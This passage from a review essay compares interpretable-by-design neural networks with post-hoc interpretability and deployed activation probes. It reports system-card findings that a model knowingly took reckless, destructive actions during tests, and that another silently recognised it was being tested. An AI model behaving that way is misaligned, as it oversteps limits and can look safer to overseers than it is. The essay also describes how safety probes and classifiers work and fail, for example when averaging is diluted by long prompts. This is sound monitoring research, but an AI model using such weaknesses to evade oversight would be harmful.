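| ResNet-50, first version | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 2.0× |
| ResNet-50, second version | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0× |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0× |
| ViT-Ti (smallest) | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9.0× |
| ViT-L (largest) | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 1.4× |
| ViT-L with convolutions | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | Never matched |

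Conversion lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points across the 12 networks, but the strongest original lost the most. The two versions of ResNet-50 share an architecture, but the second is more accurate because its developers trained it for longer on more varied versions of the pictures. Conversion shrank the second version's lead from 4.8 points to 0.8. Some of the gains in weaker networks probably came from the extra training, and the main comparison includes no ordinary network trained for the same additional time. The near-zero average may underestimate how much accuracy a well-trained model would lose.

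Conversion greatly improved the explanations. One test measures how much of the explanation for a class falls on the right picture in a grid of pictures from different classes. ResNet-18 scored about 21 per cent before conversion and 88 per cent after. Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, which matches images with captions, by training a B-cos version to reproduce its image activations. The converted model came closer to CLIP's accuracy than an earlier method did by fitting a linear layer to a frozen B-cos network.

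### Five features per class

Making only the final step readable may not require retraining the network. In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) froze a ResNet34 and replaced its classifier with one that finds the most similar prototype, an average of training examples from one class. Accuracy on birds fell from 79.1 to 78.6 per cent. ProtoPNet, which learns its prototypes while training the whole network, reached 66.4 per cent in the same experiments. Boubekki and Clemmensen also warn that what researchers learn from an altered architecture may not apply to the ordinary network it replaces.

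The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, or QPM, changes the network's features. *QPM* (2025) selects 50 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 final features and assigns five of them to each class, choosing features that fit their classes and differ from one another. The network then trains further with these assignments fixed, and a class's score is the sum of its five features. *DINO-QPM* (2026) explains that the features adapt to their assigned classes during this further training and become easier to interpret. Sharing a feature between classes encourages it to represent a general property, such as a red eye, without concept labels.

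A QPM feature can still be polysemantic, for example by responding to both gulls and sparrows. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, November 2026) splits such features without changing the QPM's weights. For each feature, it records which parts of the earlier layers are active in images that trigger the feature, groups the images by these patterns, and treats each group as a separate concept. On ImageNet, features split into about five concepts on average. On a mixture of bird and car pictures, every concept contained only birds or only cars.

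| Dataset | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: QPM and MonoQPM | Log loss: original | Log loss: QPM | Log loss: MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 86.6% | 85.1% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cars | 92.1% | 91.8% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.2% | 0.96 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

The QPM conversion reduced performance more than the drop in accuracy suggests. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, but the log loss rose by 0.39 nats, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right class fell from about 38 to 26 per cent.

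MonoQPM cannot change the QPM's top answer, because its rule for deciding which concept is present starts from that answer. Suppose a feature for gulls and sparrows is active, and the QPM ranks a gull highest among the feature's classes. MonoQPM then marks the gull concept as present and lowers the sparrows' scores, leaving the gull's score unchanged. The unchanged accuracy therefore follows from the rule and is not evidence that concepts can be separated without losing accuracy. The explanation is also partly circular, because the prediction determines which concept is marked as present.

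Splitting the features did improve the ranking of the other classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues had each model return a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. At a rate of 88 per cent on ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets were 34 per cent smaller than the QPM's. On a related measure of how much plausibility a model gives to wrong classes, where lower is better, the original scored 5.5, the QPM 20.5 and MonoQPM 16.5. MonoQPM thus recovered about a quarter of the loss from conversion, and on birds it recovered all of it.

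### Computation compared with training from scratch

Arya and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Converting a trained network was on average 5.2 times faster than training from scratch, counting only the ten networks that matched the from-scratch accuracy. The speed-up was smaller for larger networks. Among the plain vision transformers, it was ninefold for the two smallest and 1.4-fold for the largest. In the family with added convolutions, the two largest never matched the from-scratch accuracy. All these networks are small by current standards, so the trend is a reason for caution about converting large models.

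For language models, the saving in computation looks much larger, although no matched comparison exists. Converting OLMo-7B took 14 days on a single H100 GPU, or 336 GPU-hours. Pretraining Steerling-8B, a model of similar size with a different constraint, took roughly 160,000 GPU-hours on the older A100. Even if an H100 is three times as fast as an A100, the conversion took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in that pretraining. Draye and colleagues leave open whether training with sparse attention from the start would produce simpler circuits.

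Closing more than 99 per cent of the attention edges doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the model, because it still has to compare every query with every key to determine which gates to open. The team's program for gated attention is slightly less efficient than the standard program for attention.

Splitting a finished QPM's features took Norrenbrock and colleagues a few minutes for the bird dataset. For ImageNet it took almost 12 hours, more than half of it spent fitting the statistical models that group the images. It also needed 300 gigabytes of memory, because they had tuned the program on small datasets and it holds the data for all the features at once. Before that, selecting the QPM's features had taken about 11 hours on ImageNet, followed by 40 passes of further training.

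## Reports from use: which approach is applied to released models

Developers of the largest language models use post-hoc interpretation to examine a model's activations before release, and they run probes alongside the model while people use it. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which is far smaller, is the clearest example of a released language model that is interpretable by design. Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products.

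### Examining models before release

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced audits based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

In April 2026, Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered most. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic trained the SAE on a snapshot of the model taken during post-training, the stage that shapes how a model responds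 to users. If training continued afterwards, the features might fit the released model less well.

Anthropic has also tried replacing the dictionary of features with ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a text description, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

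Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, although it didn't mention this in its output. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. The team checked its findings by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts.

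The method needs these checks because its training rewards sentences for helping the second copy rebuild the activation, not for being true. A false sentence could still help, much as a concept bottleneck's score for "young" can carry information about sex. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models.

They also had automated agents work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, where the answer was already known. Agents that could use the descriptions did better than the baselines, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is stronger evidence than the audit of Opus 4.6, because nobody knows how many problems in Opus 4.6 the method missed.

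Two system cards from June 2026 report similar findings. In tests, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. A record of the actions alone couldn't distinguish a mistake from a knowing breach. Clearer instructions might prevent a mistake, but they are less likely to help if the model already represents the rule and acts against it. However, a feature associated with wrongdoing may also activate simply because the text describes something destructive.

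The card for Claude Sonnet 5 shows why researchers have to compare internal findings with behaviour. Anthropic found that the model's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that awareness of being tested only modestly affected its behaviour.

### Probes on Claude

Audits happen before release, whereas probes can check every conversation afterwards. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size. The probes added almost no computation because they used activations the model had already computed.

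Anthropic then built a larger system around a probe to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it works:

1. A linear probe scores each exchange while Claude is writing its answer.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which the team made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5.
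3. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If it is too high, the system refuses the request.

The team estimates that a probe using every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the full system in a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally records its decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The table compares the full system with three versions that had no probe.

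| System | Relative computation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, separate classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system needed an eighth as much computation as the most computationally efficient version without a probe, but it refused slightly more requests. In the team's tests, a probe used alone also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. The second stage therefore both improves detection and prevents some wrongful refusals.

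Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new system would add about 1 per cent to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7 per cent for the original classifiers. It also reports an 87 per cent fall in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The first row of the paper's table gives 0.073 per cent for a more recent version of the original design, and compared with that version, refusals fell by only about a third. The 0.05 per cent is a share of all traffic, so some of the flagged requests may have been harmful.

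On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe tended to make different mistakes from the classifier.

### Probes on Gemini and Beam

Google DeepMind uses probes in versions of Gemini available to the public. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes these probes, which look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to act as classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than using Flash for every case, at about a fiftieth of the cost. These results come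 from test sets, not live traffic.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Suppose a probe gives 20 harmful tokens a score of 4 each and the other 180 tokens a score of −1. The average is −0.5, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt classifies it as harmless. Kramár and colleagues instead used probes that take the highest score of any single token or ten-token window, which is 4 in this example. They trained these probes on short prompts because training on long ones would have cost more than ten times as much.

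Reflection AI has published more detailed measurements for its model Beam-501B-A23B, which has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion for each token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled passages from conversations in which models used software tools. They compared it with Kimi K3, a general language model prompted to classify the same text. Both used thresholds intended to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations.

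| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations containing harm detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe outperforms Kimi K3 mainly at finding which part of a conversation is harmful, and the two are close at deciding whether a conversation contains any harm. The probe was also trained on labels for this exact task, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt. The labels came from another language model, so the percentages measure agreement with that model's judgement. When Alfano and colleagues inspected passages that the probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, many appeared to contain harmful content.

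When misuse is rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if it flags few harmless sessions. Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful, and the probe flags 94.1 per cent of harmful sessions and 0.56 per cent of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would correctly flag 941 and wrongly flag about 5,600, so about one alarm in seven would be correct. A second check, like the one Anthropic uses, is therefore valuable even when the first is accurate.

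How much the probe slows Beam depends on the hardware. With 64 simultaneous users on four GPUs, sharing one of those GPUs with the probe lowered Beam's output by 4.8 per cent and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss to 0.6 per cent, but output per GPU was then about 20 per cent lower than with four GPUs and no probe.

### What deployed probes explain

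OpenAI also uses probes, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The use of probes by several developers is good evidence that activations of frozen networks contain information worth monitoring.

It is weaker evidence that developers understand how these models reach their answers. The most accurate probes can also be harder to interpret, so developers can face pressure to trade interpretability for accuracy in the probe instead of the model. The probe for Beam is a small recurrent network, which updates an internal state after every token and doesn't have a single direction to examine, as a linear probe does. It detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 83.3 per cent for a simpler network that scored each token separately.

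Probes can also make a product worse without making the model worse, because they can wrongly block requests that the model could have answered well. Developers also have to train and test a probe for each model, because the directions in one model's activations generally don't carry over to another's.

### Clarity

Guide Labs offers a product based on the opposite approach. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an invitation-only research preview of a chatbot on 3 June 2026. The chatbot runs on the instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B.

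Users can click on part of an answer to see which concepts contributed to it, and amplify or suppress a concept without rewriting the prompt. In one demonstration, a question about African fauna produced an answer about land animals. Amplifying the concept "Marine Sea Life" changed the answer to one about fish. The operator of an ordinary model could try this with an SAE, but would first have to train one and find a suitable feature.

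Another panel shows the training passages that most resemble part of the answer. Resemblance is weaker evidence than influence, because the model might have written the same words without seeing those passages.

The most ambitious demonstration concerns bias. A user asked the model to describe a computer scientist, and it described a man. When the user suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral. Plant and Guo concluded that people could be more confident in using the chatbot for hiring, but one neutral description doesn't support that conclusion. The model could still favour men while avoiding gendered words, so a better test would give it identical job applications under male and female names and compare its recommendations.

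Plant and Guo also call Steerling the first model with interpretability built in during training. That claim is too broad, because Koh and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models in 2020 and Anthropic's SoLU language models date from 2022. The announcement includes no benchmark results, customer names or examples of use in medicine or another regulated field. The concept bottleneck models for knee X-rays and skin lesions were research models tested on stored images, so they aren't evidence of such use either.

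Clarity shows that a company can offer a general chatbot with a built-in concept layer. The work on Claude, Gemini and Beam published up to November 2026 applies interpretability tools to models after training. A leading laboratory could still have trained a flagship model to be interpretable by design without announcing it.

### Why wide use does not settle the question

Post-hoc tools would probably be more common even if networks with built-in concepts were easier to understand, because a company can discard a probe that doesn't work, while a mistake in a built-in design could affect everything the model does. The wide use of probes therefore shows that they are convenient and useful for detection, but not that they explain models better.

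Companies also decide which analyses to publish. They may write up an interesting feature but not mention weeks spent on an unsuccessful search. Readers can't calculate a success rate from the published cases without knowing how many searches failed.

It is also hard to tell how much interpretability affects decisions about a model. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after behavioural failures in cybersecurity tests. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.

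A fair comparison would need two models of similar capability, one ordinary and one interpretable by design, with the same hidden faults planted in both. Separate teams with equal time and computing budgets would look for the faults, and the organisers would count correct findings and false alarms. Anthropic's test with a deliberately misaligned model had a known fault, but it compared only tools for ordinary models.

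### Whether explanations help people

Controlled studies can test whether an explanation helps people judge or correct a model. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of explanation for image classifiers on nearly 1,000 participants. One was Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the parts of an image that most affected the answer. The other three came from networks designed to be interpretable: BagNet, which classifies small patches of an image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of an image with learned examples.

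Explanations of both kinds tended to make people trust the model's answer even when it was wrong, and people couldn't reliably use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a network's computation without helping users notice the network's mistakes. The study doesn't isolate the effect of building interpretability in, because the methods also differed in what they showed people and in the networks they explained.

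Correcting a concept is a more direct use of an explanation, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Simulated corrections helped greatly on knee X-rays, while real users who edited post-hoc bottlenecks did no better than chance. Guide Labs' human study didn't test whether Steerling-8B's concepts help people predict or correct its answers.
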